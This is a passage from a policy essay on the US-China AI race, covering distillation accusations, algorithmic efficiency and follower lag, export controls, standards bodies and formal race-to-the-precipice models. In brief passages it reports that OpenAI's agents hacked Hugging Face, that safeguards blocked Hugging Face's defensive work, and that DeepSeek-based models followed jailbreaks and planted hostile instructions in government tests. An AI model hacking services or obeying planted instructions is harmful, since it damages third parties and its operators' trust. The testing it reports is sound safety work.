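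Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive when chips are scarce because a lab can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it in training.

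Distillation can help a developer catch up, but it is a poor way to take the lead. The student model must already be capable, and training it still takes chips. It learns only what the questions bring out, so it may copy the teacher's coding habits but miss skills that nobody asked about or that the teacher's safeguards block. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could end up waiting for others' breakthroughs.

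### The accusations against Chinese labs

In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still distilling its models. The same month, Anthropic said that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million to Moonshot. Sixteen million exchanges is a lot of material for fine-tuning, since DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models, but it is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch, which takes trillions of words.

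According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios later made the more specific charge that Moonshot had improved Kimi K3 with the best outputs of Claude Fable and had access to restricted Nvidia GB300 chips. Moonshot denied distilling Fable. It announced K3 about five weeks after Fable 5's public release, which could be enough time for a last round of fine-tuning, but K3's basic abilities must have come from earlier work.

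The Decoder treats K3's poor hacking scores as indirect support for the charge. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn general knowledge and programming but little about attacks. K3 had roughly that mix of strengths. But a lab that hadn't trained its model for hacking would have got the same result.

K3.1 Pro is evidence on the other side. By October it matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated network attacks, although Moonshot had removed hacking material from the model's training data. If Anthropic's safeguards worked, Moonshot could not have copied this skill directly from Claude. Moonshot's explanation, that it used much more compute for post-training, fits better. Some of the skill could still have come from Claude indirectly, because a model that has learned to program well from Claude's answers will also be better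 at finding flaws in programs.

Z.ai seems to depend more on distillation. It had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but delayed it, partly because defences against distillation were becoming more effective, one person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. The new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says the model's new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

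When the two governments discussed the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects likewise doubts that new limits on distillation would decide the balance. Z.ai's delay shows that distillation saves some labs time, but K3.1 Pro's progress makes it hard to accept that distillation is the main reason China's best lab has narrowed the gap.

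### Efficiency, and how long a follower should take

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. The paper also includes the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, highlights a more surprising disclosure, that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less.

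About 29,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% of their top speed. A large Chinese company could plausibly gather that many chips or their equivalent, so a chip shortage need not stop it from training a model on that scale. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource, because labs also need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. An American lab's extra chips help most with these uses. Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may also have used more than 10^26 operations, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

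Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast algorithms improve. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* like this:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

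This gives a simple prediction. If a follower has a fraction *r* of the leader's compute and the required compute falls sixfold a year, the follower reaches the leader's present capability after ln(1/*r*) / ln(6) years. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Wait with a third of the compute | Wait with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 19 months | 40 months |
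| 6 times | 7 months | 15 months |
| 9 times | 6 months | 13 months |
| 50 times | 3 months | 7 months |

All these rates fall within the range of published estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of two to six a year, based on a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues get a factor of nine when they track the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, and their results for the three Llama families range from one (no progress) to 50.

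At the central rate of six, a three-month lag would mean that Chinese labs had 64% as much compute as the leader, and a six-month lag would mean 41%. Both are much higher than Epoch AI's ratio of one to five, or 20%. The calculation assumes that the follower's compute stays constant during the lag, so this difference does not by itself show that Chinese labs are copying or hiding chips.

In fact, labs keep adding chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If a Chinese lab's compute grows that fast and algorithms improve sixfold a year, its effective compute grows thirtyfold, and the wait falls to about four months for a lab with a third of the leader's compute and eight months for one with a tenth. These figures are close to the observed lags, so ordinary growth in compute and better algorithms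 may explain most of why the lag is so short. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the compute behind many frontier models has recently grown more slowly than fivefold a year, which would put the wait between these figures and those that assume no added chips.

The prediction also assumes that both countries use the same methods at the same time. If American labs keep a method secret for three months, the wait is three months longer. Another assumption is that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones, which would put a follower further behind. The effect should be modest for a lab with a third of the leader's compute and much larger for one with a hundredth.

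Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data, so the prediction is a rough estimate of what a follower could do without copying. If Chinese labs kept beating it by a wide margin, they might be distilling heavily, using more chips than outsiders know about, or inventing better methods than American labs. American labs might also be releasing their models late, or the benchmarks might overstate what Chinese models can do.

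### Money and people

According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. These figures exaggerate the difference in what the two countries spend, because they leave out most Chinese state money and what companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance spend from their own revenue. American technology companies also spend heavily from revenue, so counting everything would not close the gap. Spending also overstates the American advantage in building frontier models, because engineers cost less in China and much of the American money goes to data centres that serve customers or to companies that do not build such models.

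Even so, Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight labs to run into money trouble before American ones do, possibly by the end of 2026, with weaker models following three to nine months later. A lab that gives its weights away finds it harder to charge for them. Paying customers also help a lab improve its models. When engineers use Claude Code or Codex at work, Anthropic and OpenAI can see which tasks their models fail at and train on similar ones. If this kind of training becomes more important, the company with the most professional users will have an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy by training on its models' answers.

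The AI Index also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, mostly in the latest year. This is a bad sign for the American lead, which immigrants have done a great deal to build, but it doesn't show that people who would have moved there went to Chinese labs instead. A lack of talent doesn't seem to be holding those labs back, since Interconnects credits open-weight developers with plenty of it.

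### Do the controls slow China or speed up its self-reliance?

Nvidia opposes the controls, arguing that each restriction creates customers for Huawei, and Beijing's behavior gives this argument some support. In August 2025, soon after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, Chinese authorities reportedly urged companies not to buy the chip. Beijing evidently wanted a domestic industry even when foreign chips were available, so loosening the controls may not bring the customers back. But Xi asked for looser controls on his visit in September 2026, which suggests he doesn't think they are helping China.

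People in this dispute often confuse two kinds of control. Limits on selling finished chips give Huawei more customers, while limits on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory make it harder for Huawei to supply them. Someone could therefore accept Nvidia's argument about finished chips and still want tighter limits on the machines. If the controls as a whole were speeding up China's self-reliance, Huawei's output should be gaining on Nvidia's, but it falls further behind in the forecast that Anthropic cites.

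Scarcity has also pushed Chinese labs to economise. GLM-5.4 gets more from a smaller model, and distillation gets more from each expensive query. These efficiency gains will still be useful if China later has plenty of chips. The controls probably slow Chinese labs now, as Moonshot's expected delay suggests, but they may produce stronger competitors in ten years. Amodei would accept that trade-off because he thinks AI's critical period will come by 2030, whereas Ding expects the contest to last for decades and so has more reason to worry about stronger competitors later.

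### When a small lead could grow

The discussion so far has assumed that research moves at about the same pace in both countries, but AI that does AI research could change that. A company uses its best model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, which helps it build a better model sooner, and the better model speeds up the next round. A follower gets the same kind of help, but from a weaker model.

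Suppose a company three months ahead of its rival begins to work 1.5 times as fast. Over the next year it does as much research as the rival would do in 18 months, so its lead grows from three months to nine.

A leader with more chips than its follower would pull further ahead. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. With equal labour, a lab with three times as much research compute would progress 1.6 times as fast, and a lab with ten times as much would progress 2.8 times as fast. The lab with more chips could also run more AI researchers, which would increase its advantage.

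This formula implies that American labs should have been pulling away for years, but the lag has shrunk since 2024. Ideas spread through papers, departing staff, published weights and distillation, and a follower that can copy a result skips the failed experiments behind it. A lead would compound only if the leader found new methods faster than they leaked. Secrecy and defences against distillation therefore matter as much as speed.

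METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Tadepalli. He puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, which also speeds up research. METR is very uncertain about its findings, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

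The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests a simpler cause, that Anthropic may just have made the same jump as OpenAI a year later, which would be a one-off gain. OpenAI's scores on the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. At that time, AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster by about the same amount in late 2025.

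Newer figures from Anthropic are harder to explain that way. 机器之心 reports that the company's unreleased models scored 175.8 in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November on its own version of the ECI. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, scored 179.4, so the company already had a better one in September. The unreleased models gained more than ten points in about three months, a much faster rate than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured on the public index. However, the two scales differ somewhat, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

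Ho and colleagues simulated how soon outsiders could detect a real acceleration in AI progress. A doubling of the pace usually showed up in benchmark scores within two or three months. But the method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration, so one quarter of rapid gains is weak evidence of a real acceleration. Loss can also mislead. 机器之心 cites METR's finding that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a similar acceleration in its ECI scores.

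Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their compute. The research and compute figures would help show whether a faster pace came from AI or from extra chips. They would not show whether the American lead was growing, because AI could speed up Chinese research just as much. To show that, China's lag would need to lengthen over several releases in a row, measured on the same private tests for both countries' models. Public models do not show a lengthening lag yet. It would probably appear first in unreleased models, and Moonshot and DeepSeek have published nothing comparable about theirs.

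## Whether the leader gets to set infrastructure and safety standards

Supporters of staying ahead expect that if the American lead lasts or grows, the United States will have the power to write the world's rules for AI. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), made it policy to get other countries to adopt American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models".

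Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, doubts that a lead is enough to set technical standards. American labs could stay slightly ahead and still lose that power if most of the world builds on cheaper Chinese models. On this view, whoever has the most users sets the standards. But safety standards spread very differently from standards for making machines work together.

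### Why compatibility spreads more easily than safety

A compatibility standard lets products work together, like the shape of a plug. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how an early lead in users can lock such a standard in. In his model, a person choosing between technologies A and B picks A if:

*a* + *r* × (users of A) > *b* + *r* × (users of B)

Here *a* and *b* are what each technology is worth on its own, and *r* is the value each existing user adds. Suppose B is worth 10 points more than A on its own, and every thousand users add one point to a technology's value. Once A has over 10,000 more users than B, newcomers choose A even though B is better on its own, and each newcomer makes A harder to leave.

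Nvidia's CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its chips, fits this model well. It dates from 2007 and officially supports only Nvidia's chips. Engineers learn CUDA because so much software depends on it, and then they write more software that depends on it.

For a safety test, *r* is close to zero. A hospital in Jakarta gains almost nothing if its AI supplier tests whether a model will help with bioweapons in the same way as a supplier in Texas. Much of the test's benefit also goes to people who have no part in the sale. Developers have more reason than customers to want a common test, because it saves them from running a different one for every country.

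Even a successful compatibility standard may not tie users to the company that wrote it. Because OpenAI was early and popular, its format for sending requests to a model became so common that DeepSeek and Moonshot accept it too. This makes it easier for competitors to win OpenAI's customers, who can switch from GPT to Moonshot's Kimi by changing a few lines of code.

### Committees where each country has one vote

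The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission set up the main international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017. National standards institutes send delegates, and each participating country has one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

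An American institute runs the committee's secretariat. The delegates first met in Beijing in April 2018, under a chairman who then worked for Huawei. Neither country needed the world's best model to get those positions. Influence in such committees comes mostly from sending engineers to meetings for years and drafting text that other delegations can accept.

The committee's best-known standard, its 2023 standard on managing AI systems, also shows how little a safety standard can require. A company that follows it has to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and review its own performance. The standard doesn't limit a model's capabilities, so a company could comply fully and still release a model that is very good at hacking.

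The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 194 member states, also publishes voluntary standards, which governments without the staff to write their own often adopt. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. Chinese companies were strong in surveillance equipment, so this is some evidence that market leaders get to write standards, though it also helped that they submitted drafts.

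A frontier lead helps a country shape standards in one way. A committee that wants to standardise tests for dangerous capabilities needs people who have worked with models that have those capabilities, and many of these people work at American labs. But a standard usually takes years to write, and the leading model changes every few months.

### What happened with 5G

The research firm Dell'Oro estimated that Huawei had roughly 30% of the world market for telecom equipment in 2020. Huawei also did much of the work on the 5G standard. In 2016 3GPP, the industry partnership that writes the standard, chose two methods for correcting transmission errors. Control signals use one that Huawei had championed, and users' data uses one that the American chip designer Qualcomm had backed.

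The United States had no major maker of 5G base stations, yet Qualcomm helped write the standard and earns royalties from it. Huawei also influenced the standard, but that did not protect its sales. In 2020 Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The replacement equipment follows the same standard, including the part Huawei championed.

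Market share still mattered, because Huawei's sales paid for its research and for the engineers it sent to meetings. The US government also found that shutting out a rival can reduce its own influence. After it restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, some American companies held back in standards meetings that Huawei attended because they feared breaking the law, and the Commerce Department had to write an exception in June 2020.

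The 5G standard did not establish whether equipment was safe. In 2019, British inspectors found serious flaws in Huawei's software engineering, although its equipment worked with other companies'. Each government then decided for itself whether to allow Huawei's equipment.

### The American package

Trump's order created the American AI Exports Program to sell American AI abroad as a package. It is now the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence". The Commerce Department launched it in October 2025 but took no proposals until April 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. By the end of June, groups of companies had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026).

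The department named the first 33 groups on November 16. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". These packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. The software company Salesforce, for example, is offering its cloud system and AI agents, which run on its own and other companies' models.

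The figure of 33 refers to sellers, and nobody has published the number of buyers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) warns that a place on the menu does not guarantee an export licence or a customer. Each group must cover five layers, from chips and data to models, security and applications, but buyers are free to take only some of them. On November 30 the department also opened the programme to companies that want help with a single deal and do not offer the full set.

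In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worried in June that the government would just approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The same concern applies to a much larger deal from late November, which allows Qatar to import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Gulf governments had wanted such chips for years, so the sale provides little evidence about whether Washington can win over an undecided country.

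The packages include few safety requirements. William Kimmitt, the official in charge of the programme, said in an International Trade Administration press release that he wanted the world's AI infrastructure built on American "technology, standards, and values". But standards, which the White House had listed as part of the package, are not one of the five layers. Applicants have to describe their privacy and cybersecurity measures, which should follow guidance from NIST "or comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets", so even the cybersecurity standards need not be American. The call for proposals includes no requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities.

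Officials were much stricter about who makes the technology. They generally want American content to make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, and they reject any package that includes an open-weight model from a company based in, or controlled from, a "country of concern" such as China. A package with a poorly tested American model could meet all these conditions.

Washington has the leverage to ask for more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November chip rule, threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. Washington is using that leverage to keep computing capacity away from Chinese companies. It could also make chip licences depend on safety testing, but so far it hasn't.

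### Chinese models, clouds and chips abroad

China's most successful AI export is open-weight models. Luong reports that by March 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen, more than for any other model family. Low prices were a large part of Chinese models' appeal. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index.

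Chinese labs have also influenced how others build models. Luong credits DeepSeek's R1 with popularizing very large open models that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only the relevant parts of a model work on each word. DeepSeek did not invent the design, but it made these large versions popular by publishing a good method while it was still behind.

Download and derivative counts are a poor measure of this kind of influence:

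- A derivative may be a serious product, a student's experiment or just a compressed copy of the original.
- One company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated system downloads the same file every night and serves nobody.
- Nobody can download a closed model, so the counts leave out Claude, Gemini and most of GPT.
- Growth rates depend on the starting point. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, but R1 came out only in January.

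Better measures would be how much work people do with each model, what they pay for it and how hard it would be for them to switch.

Chinese hardware and cloud services have spread less. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in mid-2025, and Alibaba about 4%. Huawei makes too few AI chips to export many. Foreign buyers also have to consider Washington's reaction. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world might break American export rules. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement about the chips within a day or so.

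Buyers can also mix the layers. A company in Brazil can run Qwen on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud while following Brazilian privacy law. It would depend on American companies for computing and on Alibaba for the model, and neither the American nor the Chinese government would have set its safety rules.

### Beijing's draft export controls

In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to serve foreign customers through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and promises simpler licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology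 would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

The draft would let Beijing keep winning users with open models while gaining a way to withhold something more valuable later. Washington does something similar with chips. Both governments want other countries to depend on their technology, and want to be able to withhold it. A cautious buyer may therefore prefer open weights, because no government can take back a file the buyer has already downloaded.

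For the same reason, open weights give Beijing little control. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that are censored in China, and published the new version. Users can remove safeguards in the same way. Most people never modify a model, so Beijing can still influence them through the developer's defaults. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested.

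### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most direct attempt to shape global rules is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. For a year no country announced that it would join. Then 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reported eight more signatures at the end of July, including those of Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania.

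WAICO is still being set up. China's NPC Standing Committee approved the founding agreement on November 6, in *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that 38 countries were founding members and that China was the first to ratify. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, quote him as saying that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on building AI capacity in developing countries. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the members want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", but that goal is far too general for an engineer to test.

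The organisation appeals to countries that feel left out. At the launch, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China could offer these countries a place in it even though its best models were behind the American ones.

Thirty-eight countries are also about a fifth of the ITU's membership, which would be a useful bloc if they voted together, but they may not. Indonesia and Brazil both signed, but they are among the five countries that now need a licence for advanced American chips, so they have reason to stay on good terms with Washington. The members may also care more about access than safety. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial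 of technology". No major Western democracy was among the original 29.

### Rules backed by a market

The European Union has the most ambitious law on frontier models, although none of its companies competes for the lead in frontier AI. Its AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. By Luong's figures, the rule would cover both xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 operations, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 1.5 × 10^25.

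The EU's regulatory power comes from its roughly 450 million fairly rich consumers. A company that wants European customers has to meet European rules, and if making two versions of a product is expensive, it will often apply those rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Frontier models partly fit this pattern. A developer trains a large model once, so tests and security measures added during training protect users in every country.

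Deployment is much easier to divide by region. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from Europe, citing uncertainty about regulation. Developers can also decline to cooperate beyond what the law requires. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code to help companies comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

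The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's sale. These powers are too new to show whether European rules will change how American or Chinese companies train their models. Competition has already put pressure on the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of it, partly because the supporting technical standards were late.

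The United States also uses its influence against such rules. In the July 2025 order, Trump told the State Department to look for foreign regulations that make American products less competitive, and to encourage "pro-innovation" rules in partner countries. If American leadership does let the United States shape other countries' AI laws, this administration may use that power to push for fewer safety requirements.

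### Shared tests

Governments can also spread safety practice by developing tests that others want to use. In 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute published Inspect, free software for testing models, and testers in other countries have adopted it. That November, nine countries and the EU formed a network of government testing institutes. Its members included Kenya and Singapore, which have no frontier labs. A small country can contribute a good test in its own language or on a problem that larger countries have neglected.

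A lead matters more in safety testing than in the standards committees. Testers who want to know whether a test can detect an advanced hacking ability need a model that has it. British testers can examine unreleased American models only because the companies let them, and Washington could discourage the companies from doing so. But anyone can test open weights, so CAISI could evaluate DeepSeek without the company's help.

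In that evaluation, published in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow hostile instructions planted in their work. A bank or hospital should care about differences this large.

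The announcement also reads like advertising. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results proved that "American AI dominates" and promised that his department would keep the lead by "setting the standards". Other governments will find it harder to accept CAISI's tests as neutral if officials use them to sell American products. Outsiders also cannot repeat the whole evaluation, because some of the 19 benchmarks were private.

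Users may also see safeguards as a defect. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. Its chief executive told the Security Council that his team used an open Chinese model instead. A customer in that position has a reason to avoid the stricter product, which works against lock-in.

### How much of the claim holds

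The claim is strongest for infrastructure. Nvidia's chips and software and the American clouds are widely used and would be expensive to replace. This gives American companies considerable influence over technical standards and Washington leverage over foreign governments. But that power comes from years of leadership in chips, software and data centres, and would not disappear if a Chinese lab had the best model for three months. Having the best model is a weaker source of influence because customers can easily switch models.

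The claim that the leader sets standards is much weaker for safety than for infrastructure. The European Union passed its AI law without a frontier lab of its own. Britain became an important tester of AI models although the frontier lab based in London, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. The United States is exporting its technology with hardly any safety conditions. A lead could still help a government spread safety standards if it chose to, for instance by making chip licences depend on testing, but buyers with a good Chinese alternative could refuse.

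A country with an overwhelming lead could still dictate terms, as in Aschenbrenner's version. No country has had such a lead in AI, so we can infer little from 5G or the past few years about what a country would do with one.

The contracts that the 33 American groups sign over the next year or two would be good evidence on the narrower claim, especially if they include safety tests that the buyer's own law doesn't require. Researchers could also check whether countries that buy American systems later adopt American tests more often than similar countries that don't buy them, and whether WAICO's members begin requiring Chinese standards in government purchasing. For open models, someone would need to sample the systems businesses run and count how many still have the developer's safeguards. The EU's first enforcement cases will show whether a large market can change how a frontier developer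 trains its models, or only what the developer sells in Europe.

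## What formal models say about close races and safety

Amodei expects a country with a long lead to use part of it to work on safety, while Katzke and Futerman expect a race to make both countries careless. Both predictions depend on how competitors respond to one another, which economists and political scientists study with game theory. Their models show what has to be true for each prediction to hold, but they cannot measure how much risk the United States and China are running.

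### A race in which safety costs speed

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

- Each team has a fixed capability, *c*.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
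- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds.

Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Complete safety lowers the score by one unit, so a lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of that reduction. If complete safety delayed a project by ten months, a lead of 0.2 would be roughly two months.

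Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is *D* ahead of its nearest rival. Once the leader has chosen its safety level *s*, the rival has two options. It can accept defeat, in which case the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the rival's average payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Or it can finish first by lowering its own safety to slightly below *s* − *D*, which makes up the whole gap and gives it an average payoff of roughly *s* − *D*.

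Cutting corners pays if *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. If the leader were more careful than *D*/*e*, the rival would overtake it. If it were less careful, it would add risk for nothing, because it wins anyway. Since safety cannot exceed 1:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*

This matches the paper's formula, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also derive from a more general model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. They also find that the rival's safety is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. At these safety levels the two scores are equal, so the leader would lose if it were any more careful.

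| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

Doubling the lead improves the leader's safety as much as halving the enmity, so both camps can cite this formula. Amodei wants to increase *D* with chip controls, while Katzke and Futerman want to reduce *e* through cooperation. A single policy can also change both. Export controls make the leader safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase the enmity. If they raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4.

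The formula uses the rival's enmity because the rival decides whether to cut corners. If the United States leads, its safety depends on how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be. Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer China a share of the benefits could therefore make American labs more careful, if Beijing believed the offer. The formula would be the same if China were ahead, so it gives no reason to prefer either country's lead.

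As a rough illustration, if the current American lead were three months and complete safety took six, as in Amodei's example of a delay, *D* would be 0.5. The leader could then maintain complete safety if the rival's enmity was 0.5 or less, but only half that level if the rival considered losing as bad as disaster.

### Knowing how close the race is

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less. They assume that capabilities are random, with every value from 0 to some maximum equally likely. A high maximum means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With a maximum of 2 and enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

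| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all its rivals are weak too. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes risks whenever a rival is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

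Knowing more about rivals can sometimes reduce the danger. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 73% if the teams know each other's capabilities and 82% if each knows only its own. More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

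AI companies and governments can see public rankings in which American and Chinese models are sometimes only a few points apart. In this formal model, that knowledge is itself dangerous, but the result assumes that the highest score always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption by adding luck. In their two-state model, a state whose score is *d* higher than its rival's wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is what they call decisiveness. Arena uses the same kind of formula to rank chatbots. With a lead of 0.2, the stronger state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5 and 98% if *m* is 20.

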